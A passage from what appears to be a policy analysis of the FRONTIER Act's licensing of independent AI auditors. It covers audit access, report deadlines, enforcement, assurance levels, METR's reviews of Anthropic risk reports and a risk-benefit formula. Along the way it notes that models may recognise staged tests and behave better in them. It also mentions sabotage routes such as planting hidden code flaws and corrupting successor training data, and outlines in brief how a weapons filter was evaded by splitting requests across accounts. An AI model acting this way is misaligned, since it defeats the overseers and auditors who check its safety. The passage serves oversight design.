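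The effects were small on average, but a small average across many tasks reveals little about the rare request that leads to a catastrophe, which is what an auditor worries about. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, also told Krywko that older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. He said the field doesn't "really know how to solve" this problem.

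Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Ordinary use will contain very few competent attempts to build a weapon, so an auditor has to stage them, and a model might recognise a staged attempt. An applicant could propose both sampling and staged attempts and still be unable to show that the combination was adequate.

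The best evidence an applicant could offer is probably a blind trial. The Under Secretary's staff could take a set of models, hide a dangerous ability or a disabled safeguard in some of them, and see which ones the applicant caught. Catching all ten of ten doctored models would not quite rule out that the applicant misses a quarter of such faults, because an auditor that bad would still get a perfect score about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). To show with similar confidence that it misses fewer than one fault in a hundred, the applicant would have to catch nearly 300 doctored models without missing any. Someone would have to build all of them, and they would contain only the kinds of fault the builders had thought of.

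Trials like this could show that one applicant was better than another, or that an applicant's methods were worthless, but not that the methods were adequate to ensure an acceptable level of risk. This is especially so because the Act defines "acceptable" by weighing a model's risks against its benefits, so the applicant would also need some way to estimate those benefits.

The Under Secretary could apply the required finding literally and license nobody, or could license the applicants with the best available methods and call those methods adequate. The second course is more likely and would do more for safety, since a mediocre adequacy assessment is better than none. But a developer that disliked a new IVO might then ask a court to set aside the IVO's licence on the ground that nothing in the record supported the finding. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring something that an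 applicant can prove, for instance that its methods are at least as good as any in use and have performed well in blind trials.

The regulations must include procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel of virologists could judge the biological part of a plan and a panel of security engineers the part on cyberattacks, which is more manageable than judging the plan as a whole. However, the panels would only advise, and the bill has no rules on who may sit on them. In such a small field, many of the people best able to judge an applicant will work for that applicant, a rival or a developer the applicant might assess.

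### Licensing a method or an organisation

The FRONTIER Act follows Hadfield and Clark's design and in effect licenses a method together with the organisation that proposes to use it. This approach is attractive because well-qualified people can still do bad audits. A team of excellent engineers might spend six months reading a developer's documents and never try to break its safeguards, and a licence based on their credentials would not prevent that.

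California's SB 813 is closer to licensing the organisation. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the Government Operations Agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the metrics behind its assessment, whether it has staff with enough technical expertise, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe their methods, a requirement worded almost the same as in the federal bill. The agency does not have to find that the systems an applicant audits will be safe, and it must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

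An agency can settle these questions by reading past audits, checking references and looking at accounts. It will need help deciding how much expertise is "sufficient", and the law requires it to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs must then summarise their methods in an annual report, but they can change them without permission. The risk is that the agency designates a team of excellent engineers who only read documents, because nothing in the statute would clearly prevent it.

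In Connecticut, the applicant does even more of the government's work. Legislators first created a pilot programme for IVOs in SB 5, then replaced it with a similar one in another bill, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. Each applicant chooses which harms it will check for. For each risk, it must propose a definition of an acceptable level, measurable metrics and targets for those metrics, and supply the data on which it based the targets.

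An applicant that wanted to verify medical chatbots might propose that no more than one answer in 100,000 should recommend a dangerous dose, cite hospital data on errors by doctors and pharmacists, and explain how it would sample the answers. The department could check each of these claims and, a year later, whether the chatbots had met the target. It would also learn something if the applicant could not name a number.

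This suits harms that happen often enough to count. An applicant could also set a target for engineered pandemics, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year, but no amount of sampling would show whether a model had met it. Connecticut also lets private bodies propose how much risk the public should bear, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to close. The Act contains no test that the department must apply when choosing among applicants, so much depends on how critically its staff read the proposals.

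The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. By then it may have approved some IVOs, but they will have verified few models and watched them only briefly. The evaluation should at least show whether organisations can state measurable targets, which would be useful to know before the federal government licensed anyone.

None of these three schemes licenses individual auditors the way states license individual doctors. An examination could establish that an auditor understood the basics, but examiners would struggle to keep it current because the main testing methods change from year to year. For catastrophic risk, it would make most sense to license organisations on criteria like California's and add blind trials of their methods. An applicant can provide evidence on both today, and the trials would expose a team that only read documents.

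### The licensing office

The Under Secretary has 180 days from the Act's passage to write the licensing regulations. The regulations must go through notice and comment, the usual federal procedure in which an agency publishes a draft and considers public comments before issuing the final rules. The licensing rules alone must cover applications, conflicts of interest, revocation, expert panels, minimum requirements for assessments and the secure handling of reports, although a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

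In the same 180 days, the Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, decide which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger further duties, and set up confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks. Even an established agency with experienced staff would find this difficult. The Act provides no automatic consequence if the deadline is missed, and no one can get a licence until the rules exist.

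The office that has to do this work does not exist yet either. The Act creates it in one line of its definitions section, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill sets no qualifications or term of office and does not establish a staff. The President nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate votes on them. Skipping the Senate would save time, since a slow confirmation could use up most of the 180 days, but it would also remove the only public occasion for asking what the nominee knows about testing AI models.

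The Act also authorises no money for the office. The Under Secretary may charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Applicants pay nothing towards the cost of examining their plans. If the office ran the blind trial with ten doctored models, it would need engineers, computing power and access to models good enough to make the test realistic, all of which are expensive.

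The June draft gave the regulator much more support. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI recover its costs through fees from both IVOs and large developers. The Secretary could also have hired technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and paid them up to the Vice President's salary. These provisions would have lasted only three years, though, and the $100 million a year would have had to cover 27 duties, of which licensing IVOs was one. An authorisation also only permits spending, and Congress must still vote the money in a separate bill. Congress could therefore fund the Under Secretary's office without an authorisation in the Act, but the office would start with a weaker claim on the budget.

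CAISI is the obvious source of expertise, because it already develops ways to evaluate advanced models. King argues that Congress should invest heavily in it without making it a regulator. Under this proposal, CAISI would supply methods that both government and industry respect, and other officials would handle licensing and enforcement. This division of labour is reasonable, and it might help CAISI keep the cooperation of companies that would be more guarded with a regulator. But the FRONTIER Act does not require the Under Secretary to consult CAISI, nor does it require CAISI to help.

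CAISI's position is also insecure. FedScoop reported that Congress had still not formally authorised it when the June draft came out. A separate bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department by statute, under a different official, the Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. If both bills passed, the under secretary who had to decide which testers to trust would not be the one with the testing expertise.

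### Who could apply

Several existing organisations have part of what an IVO needs. Transluce, METR and Apollo Research study how advanced models behave and know how to test them. Large accounting firms know how to examine a company's internal controls and have the staff to do it every six months. Neither group has much expertise in pathogens or nuclear material, so the most likely applicant is a partnership, or a new organisation that subcontracts much of the work.

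King expects the licensing system to draw in former AI company engineers, insurance industry veterans and experts from government AI safety institutes. The engineers would be the most useful, but also the hardest to license because many will still own shares in their former employers. Insurers have long experience of pricing rare disasters, but mostly ones with a longer record than AI has.

There seems to be no published count of the people who could do this work, and the trade associations that called the supply almost non-existent had a motive to say so. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise no one on the audit team can judge that part of the work. If such a team had 30 people and six companies fell into the Act's top tier, the country would need 180 specialists, assuming none worked for more than one client. This roughly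 matches Stein and colleagues' estimate for a public auditor. Sharing specialists between clients would reduce the number but give the same people access to competing companies' secrets.

Recruiting a total of 180 people may be difficult because AI companies compete for the same specialists. An IVO also has to recruit before it has any guaranteed income. It needs credible staff to win a licence, and developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable licence is granted. Some developers may sign up early, but otherwise a new IVO will need investors or philanthropists to pay its staff for a year or more, which favours organisations that already have donors or other business.

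### When the duty to hire begins

If Congress reintroduced the Act and it became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. The Act sets no deadline for deciding applications, and a first licence in February 2028 would be quick for a new office applying an untried standard. The largest developers would then have until February 2029 to retain an IVO, and since reports are due at least every six months, the first might arrive that August. Almost two and a half years could therefore pass after the Act became law before a licensed auditor judged whether any developer's protection against catastrophe was adequate. Compliance audits would start much earlier, in March 2028, because those auditors don't need a licence.

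The one-year period begins with the first licence only if the IVO has "capacity to accept an engagement", but capacity for one engagement is enough. If the first IVO had staff for a single client, the duty would still apply a year later to every company in the top tier, and those that could not find an auditor would face daily penalties. Unlike the European code of practice, the Act makes no exception for a company that has searched for an auditor and found none. In practice, the attorney general would probably not sue a company for failing to hire an auditor when none was available. But the Under Secretary would come under strong pressure to license more IVOs quickly, including some that a more patient regulator would turn down.

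If no applicant got a licence, the duty would never begin, and the largest developers would face only compliance audits. The Secretary of Commerce could still restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would receive no referrals from IVOs, which must report such dangers within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office's first report on the supply of IVOs would be due a year after the Act became law. In the timeline above, that would be only a month after the first licence, too early to tell whether the supply was failing or had been slow to start. A simple remedy would be to set a date after which the government's own testers would assess any developer that could not find a licensed IVO.

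## What the auditor examines, and what follows from its report

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must judge whether a developer's safety framework and practices keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Suppose a developer relies on a filter to stop its model from helping with biological weapons. The IVO's testers get past the filter by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and sending them from several accounts. In interviews, the IVO also learns that an engineer reported this weakness months ago and that nobody was assigned to follow up. The IVO recommends that the developer build a way to detect linked accounts, and that it block advanced biology questions until the detection works.

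### What the auditor can see

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives gives the IVO the right to timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for its work. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules, but they must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. For example, it could require the IVO's engineers to inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on a company machine. This is sensible, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. A ban on taking notes in interviews would be harder to justify. If a restriction materially limits the assessment, the IVO must describe it in its report.

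The unlicensed firms that carry out compliance audits have similar rights of access, but developers can restrict their access more. A developer can stop them from copying documents or taking notes, and can require them to do all their reading on its premises. It can cite cybersecurity, national security or public safety, as well as trade secrets, as reasons for restricting access. The Act doesn't require these restrictions to be narrow.

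Access to staff may matter more than access to documents. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents "can't get anything done", just like an auditor given none. The Act gives IVOs a right to talk to staff but does not settle whether a company lawyer may sit in. The engineer in the example might not have mentioned the ignored warning if a lawyer had been in the room.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses dangers that arise while the developer is still building it or using it internally. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do this embedded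 work itself. The Act handles timing well because it requires ongoing assessment and covers internal use.

### The thirty days after a report

| Deadline | Who acts | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | IVO | Sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Day 14 | Developer | Tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about each recommendation |
| 7 days later | IVO | Gives the developer a signed opinion on whether these actions are adequate |
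| Day 30 | Developer | Sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

The report must describe the IVO's methods, any deficiencies it found and the corrective actions it recommends. The lead partner signs a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The government receives the report when the developer does, so the developer can't get the official version changed first. An IVO could still show the developer a draft beforehand, which would help correct mistakes but would also let the developer press for gentler wording.

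In the example, the developer might reply on day 14 that it will have a system for detecting linked accounts within three months, but that it won't block biology questions in the meantime because researchers who are paying customers depend on the answers. The IVO then has a week to decide whether this is good enough. It has to judge the detection system from the plan, because the system hasn't been built yet.

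The developer's post-assessment report summarises the IVO's main findings and includes the IVO's opinion of the developer's response. The Act doesn't require the developer to publish this opinion. The public would therefore learn on day 30 that the IVO had found a deficiency, but might not learn that it considered the response inadequate.

The developer may redact the public version of the IVO's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect certain interests, including trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security and its own "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last of these is worrying because most of an adequacy assessment is about those mechanisms. The developer in the example should remove the instructions for getting past the filter, but it might also remove the fact that anyone got past it. The developer must describe and justify what it leaves out. The US attorney general,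 or a state attorney general who has opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary has 30 days to decide. Journalists and researchers can't request a review, and the Act exempts the reports held by the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests.

### Between reports

The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading much sooner, within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A model that was safe when audited might become dangerous if the developer later lets it use a new tool.

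The Act deals with this partly through supplemental reports. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommendations would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account has become untrue, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to reply and the IVO another seven to give its opinion, and both documents must reach the Under Secretary by day 21. This is fast, but the first seven days begin only when the IVO decides, so an IVO that is slow or reluctant to decide has no deadline. The developer doesn't have to publish supplemental reports.

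The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a big change to a model, or to check whether a developer has carried out a recommendation. But developers don't have to wait for an IVO before releasing a model. If a developer released a model the day after an IVO's report, the next regular report might come six months later, when customers had moved on to the model's successor.

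### Does anyone have to fix the problem?

A developer faces penalties if it fails to hire an IVO, give it access, answer its reports or publish them, or if it makes a material misrepresentation in its post-assessment report. But no provision clearly obliges it to carry out a corrective action, and refusing to do so is not among the listed grounds for penalties. The developer in the example could reply on time that it will leave biology questions unblocked, publish the report and owe no penalty. The attorney general can ask a court to make a developer comply with the Act, but this developer would already have complied.

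Two phrases in the bill hint at a stronger duty for developers. One sentence extends the "corrective action obligations" in the section on IVOs to internal use of models, but the only such obligation in that section is to describe what the developer has done or plans to do. The sentence seems to refer to a duty that the drafters never wrote, or perhaps removed. The bill also requires the Under Secretary's licensing rules to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This could mean corrective action by developers, as it does elsewhere in the bill. But the phrase appears among rules for auditors, next to the loss of their licences, so it could equally mean that an IVO must correct its own faults. Even if the Under Secretary used it to impose a duty on developers, the bill doesn't list breach of the licensing rules among the violations it penalises.

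The rules on safety frameworks offer a better way to enforce an IVO's recommendations. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain. These requirements could include a promise to carry out an IVO's recommendations, so a developer that refused to carry them out would be violating its own framework. The developer would probably argue in court that Congress never gave the Under Secretary the power to require such a promise. The bill requires frameworks to cover how a developer uses a third party to assess its safeguards, but it doesn't require the developer to do what the third party recommends.

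As written, the bill penalizes developers more for breaking a promise than for making a poor one. If a developer's framework promises to repair any hole in a filter within 30 days and the repair takes 40, the developer could owe $10 million. If the framework promises nothing about repairs, the developer could leave the hole open without penalty. A bad result in an adequacy assessment therefore leads to correspondence, while a bad result in a compliance audit can lead directly to penalties.

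That correspondence still has some value. A report that names a serious weakness would embarrass a developer, worry its customers and give a plaintiff good evidence if someone later exploited the weakness. The Under Secretary could also keep ordering new assessments. These pressures would probably persuade a developer to make a cheap fix, but they are much less likely to make it withdraw a profitable model.

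A reasonable argument against letting IVOs order changes is that a private organisation would then control another company's products without being accountable to voters. Congress could avoid this by letting the Under Secretary make an IVO's recommendation binding after hearing from the developer. A public official would then be responsible for the order while still relying on the IVO's expertise.

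### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use in response to such a risk, even without a referral.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless there is no time. It can request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires new findings. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and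 later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, ten times the penalty for shutting out an IVO, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years. If a corrective action could end the danger, the order must describe it. This is the clearest way an IVO's recommendation could become mandatory for a developer.

Most findings of inadequacy will be less urgent than this. The hole in the filter is a serious weakness, but if only the testers know about it, the risk may not be imminent. The Act defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", and a Secretary could argue that any unblocked way to get help with a weapon is a present risk. That reading would let the Secretary use emergency orders to enforce ordinary recommendations, though a court could set aside a final order it found arbitrary. The Act also makes the emergency-order procedure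 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Four levels of assurance

The Act leaves the minimum depth of an assessment to regulations. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit should give and what is needed to achieve it. Their cost estimates are very rough.

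| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor does | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Runs its own tests for dangerous abilities and interviews key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
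| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it tested is the one in use | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Monitors continuously and reviews major decisions as managers make them | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
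| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of computing, and access to physical sites | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of testing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in more audits, so the paper's frank account of what current audits can't detect is more convincing.

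An IVO would have legal rights of access close to AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pay the auditor, and the Act has no such rule. In its first years, a good IVO could more realistically work at AAL-2, where the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

Even the most expensive audit in the table would add well under 1% to what a company in the Act's top tier spends on AI development, so cost is not a serious obstacle. But the methods for the higher levels don't fully exist yet, and few people could apply them.

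### What outside reviewers have managed so far

The closest thing to an adequacy assessment so far is a series of reviews by METR. The first review, published in October 2025, examined a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that two of its Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a later review, left a record precise enough to compare with the Act's calendar. It assesses Anthropic's argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic considered eight ways this might happen, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal critique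 and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR graded the evidence and reasoning for each claim and decided whether it agreed.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found some of the argument weak. Anthropic's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It also worried that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. One of its recommendations was that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%.

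METR began its review on February 11, 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3, and METR finished an updated review the next day. METR published both versions on March 12, 29 days after it started.

Anthropic replied six days after receiving the draft, and the Act would allow 14. METR judged the reply in one day, and the Act would allow seven. Publication came 15 days after the draft, within the limit of 30. The Act's deadlines are therefore realistic for a cooperative developer, at least when the dispute is about a document. Anthropic's revision led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones, but extending a monitoring system takes longer than rewriting an argument. The Act allows for this because it requires the developer to state only what it intends to do.

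METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before a release would not have that evidence. METR was also less independent than an IVO would be, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

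Reviewers may also find that a developer has reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. An IVO in this position should probably treat the bad evidence as a deficiency even if the model is safe, because the developer may reason just as badly about a dangerous model.

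Deeper access has led to a more serious disagreement. Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Safeguards can depend on a developer's judgment about such a threshold, and a compliance audit might not question that judgment. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

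The November review covered only one kind of risk and appeared 113 days after the date of the models it described, though part of that time passed before Anthropic had finished its own report. An IVO has to cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as governance, and repeat the whole review within six months. Several specialist teams working at once should be able to do this, but a single team working through the risks in turn probably could not.

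Some developers are already building arrangements of this kind. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This answers Chiodo's complaint that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but he also fears that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An IVO could reduce this danger by rotating its staff and having people who never visit the company review the findings.

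OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that expected an unfavorable audit could delay it or narrow the auditor's access without breaking any law.

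## How much risk is acceptable: the adequacy standard

An IVO that finds a weakness in a developer's safeguards must still decide whether the remaining risk is too high. Under the FRONTIER Act, the acceptable level of risk depends on how useful the model is. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines acceptable mitigation as "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this the benchmark for an IVO's assessment. A very useful model can therefore pass with a higher risk than a slightly useful one.

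### The test as a formula

The simplest way to write the test is:

B > p × L

B is the sum of the model's anticipated benefits, each multiplied by its probability. The probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards is p, and L is the loss if it does. The expected loss is p × L. If a model could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, the auditor calculates p × L for each and adds the results. The Act contains no formula, and an IVO could weigh benefits against expected losses using words such as "large" and "unlikely", but those words would have to stand for something like these quantities.

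In a hypothetical example, a model will bring $50 billion of benefits in a year, and the only catastrophe it might contribute to is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies value each death prevented at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, which puts the loss at about $13 trillion. Dividing $50 billion by $13 trillion gives about 1 in 260, so the model passes at any probability of catastrophe below that.

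| Chance of the pandemic | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | Passes |
| 1 in 260 | $50 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | Fails |

An auditor who estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 passes the model by a margin of $37 billion, while one who estimates it at 1 in 100 fails it by $80 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

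Doubt about the estimate also affects whether a model passes. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the chance is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that the safeguards are much weaker than they look and the chance is really 1 in 20. The average of the two, weighted by the auditor's confidence, is about 1 in 200, so the model fails even though the auditor thinks it is probably very safe. Almost all of the expected loss comes from the pessimistic case, which is the one the auditor knows least about.

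The word "ensure" might require even more caution, for instance that benefits exceed risks on every plausible estimate and not just on average. The European code of practice requires developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), but the Act doesn't mention one.

Whether a model passes also depends on the sum of its different risks. If a model had a 1 in 600 chance of contributing to each of three catastrophes of this size, each risk would pass on its own, but together they add up to 1 in 200, so the model would fail. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks and often leave out how to combine them.

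### Three weaknesses in the arithmetic

The formula is very lenient about smaller catastrophes. An incident that kills 51 people barely meets the Act's definition, and at $13 million per life it counts as $663 million of harm. A model with $50 billion of benefits would pass even if it were certain to contribute to 75 such incidents in a year. The 50-death threshold only determines which risks an IVO has to count, not how much of that risk is acceptable.

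A more serious problem is that the formula compares total benefits with total risk and ignores safeguards that the developer could easily add. Suppose the model in the illustration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to the pandemic, and a $10 million monitoring system would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. The system would reduce the expected loss by $11.7 billion, over a thousand times its cost. But the model already passes without it, so on this reading an IVO has no grounds to call the existing safeguards inadequate.

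There may be many worthwhile safeguards of this kind. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a July 2026 commentary on the June draft, cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which it is worth spending 1–5% of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic risk. Spending 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, and both figures are far above current spending. A developer could pass the Act's test while spending a tiny fraction of what such a model would justify.

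An expected-loss standard also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 1,000 certain deaths. Risk analysts often treat these differently. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual probability that one person dies, from societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths. A million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that the same number spread over decades would not. An IVO could account for this by raising L, but the Act gives no guidance on by how much.

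### What the Act leaves open

The Act defines the harms that count much more specifically than the benefits. A catastrophic risk must involve a model doing one of three things. It could give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

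The calculation excludes ordinary harms. If criminals used a model to commit $60 billion of fraud through thousands of small scams, an IVO could ignore that fraud and still count $50 billion in benefits from the model. A test that weighed all the benefits against all the harms would be harder to apply, but it would be fairer.

The benefits themselves raise several questions that the Act doesn't answer, and each could change the verdict in the illustration.

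The break-even probability depends on whose benefits count. The $50 billion might consist of $30 billion in gains to customers and $20 billion in profit. If only the customers' gains count, the break-even probability falls from 1 in 260 to about 1 in 430. Some of the profit may also be money customers would otherwise have paid to a rival, which is no gain to society. The Act also doesn't specify whether benefits and deaths abroad count.

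Whether a model passes can depend on the period over which its risk is counted. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. The model might earn its $50 billion in the first year, before something better replaces it, but the danger persists for as long as people keep copies. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the risk over ten years is about 1 in 100, and the model fails. Longer periods also require deciding how to value the future. In comments on federal benefit-cost analysis, LawAI recommended considering future generations and giving irreversible effects the same weight whenever they occur. An IVO that followed this advice could value the loss from human extinction so highly that almost no probability of it would be acceptable.

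The break-even probability depends on what the new model is compared with. If the developer's previous model already provides $45 billion of the $50 billion in benefits, the new one adds only $5 billion, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 2,600. An IVO that counts only the added benefits would, to be consistent, have to count only the added risk. A developer would prefer to count all of the benefits and only the added risk, and the definition does not clearly forbid this.

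IVOs must also assess internal models. This matters because, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the most capable models at any moment are running inside the developers. But an internal model's value is hard to measure because it has no customers and no price. If it saves $1 billion of researchers' time, it fails the adequacy standard at any risk above 1 in 13,000. The developer could reply that the model will help to build products worth far more. That may be true, but the developer will claim the same benefits again when an IVO assesses those products.

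Two IVOs could choose different but equally reasonable answers to all of these questions, and a developer would obviously prefer one set of answers to the other.

### How well can anyone estimate the risk?

Researchers have made the most progress with cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They calculate this for attackers with and without AI's help, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For evidence of what models can do, they use a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts in 2026, whereas no model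 released before that year had completed it.

They estimate that giving the public access to a model this capable would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They call this an illustration because they chose most of the inputs themselves. The $500 billion starting point has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion for the added harm. If the model's benefits were $50 billion, it would easily meet the adequacy standard at the low end of that range and fall far short at the high end.

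The estimate also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. The total would fall to $55.5 billion if AI helped defenders cancel a quarter of the added harm from phishing and other low-skill crime, and to $43.1 billion if it helped them cancel half. In the second case, a model with $50 billion of benefits would pass. An auditor's verdict could therefore depend on a guess about how quickly companies improve defences such as email filters.

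Even if this estimate were perfectly accurate, it would not fit the Act's test, because nearly three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from crimes such as phishing, which are mostly too small to count as catastrophes. An IVO needs to estimate the probability of a single enormous attack, and there are far fewer past cases to base that on.

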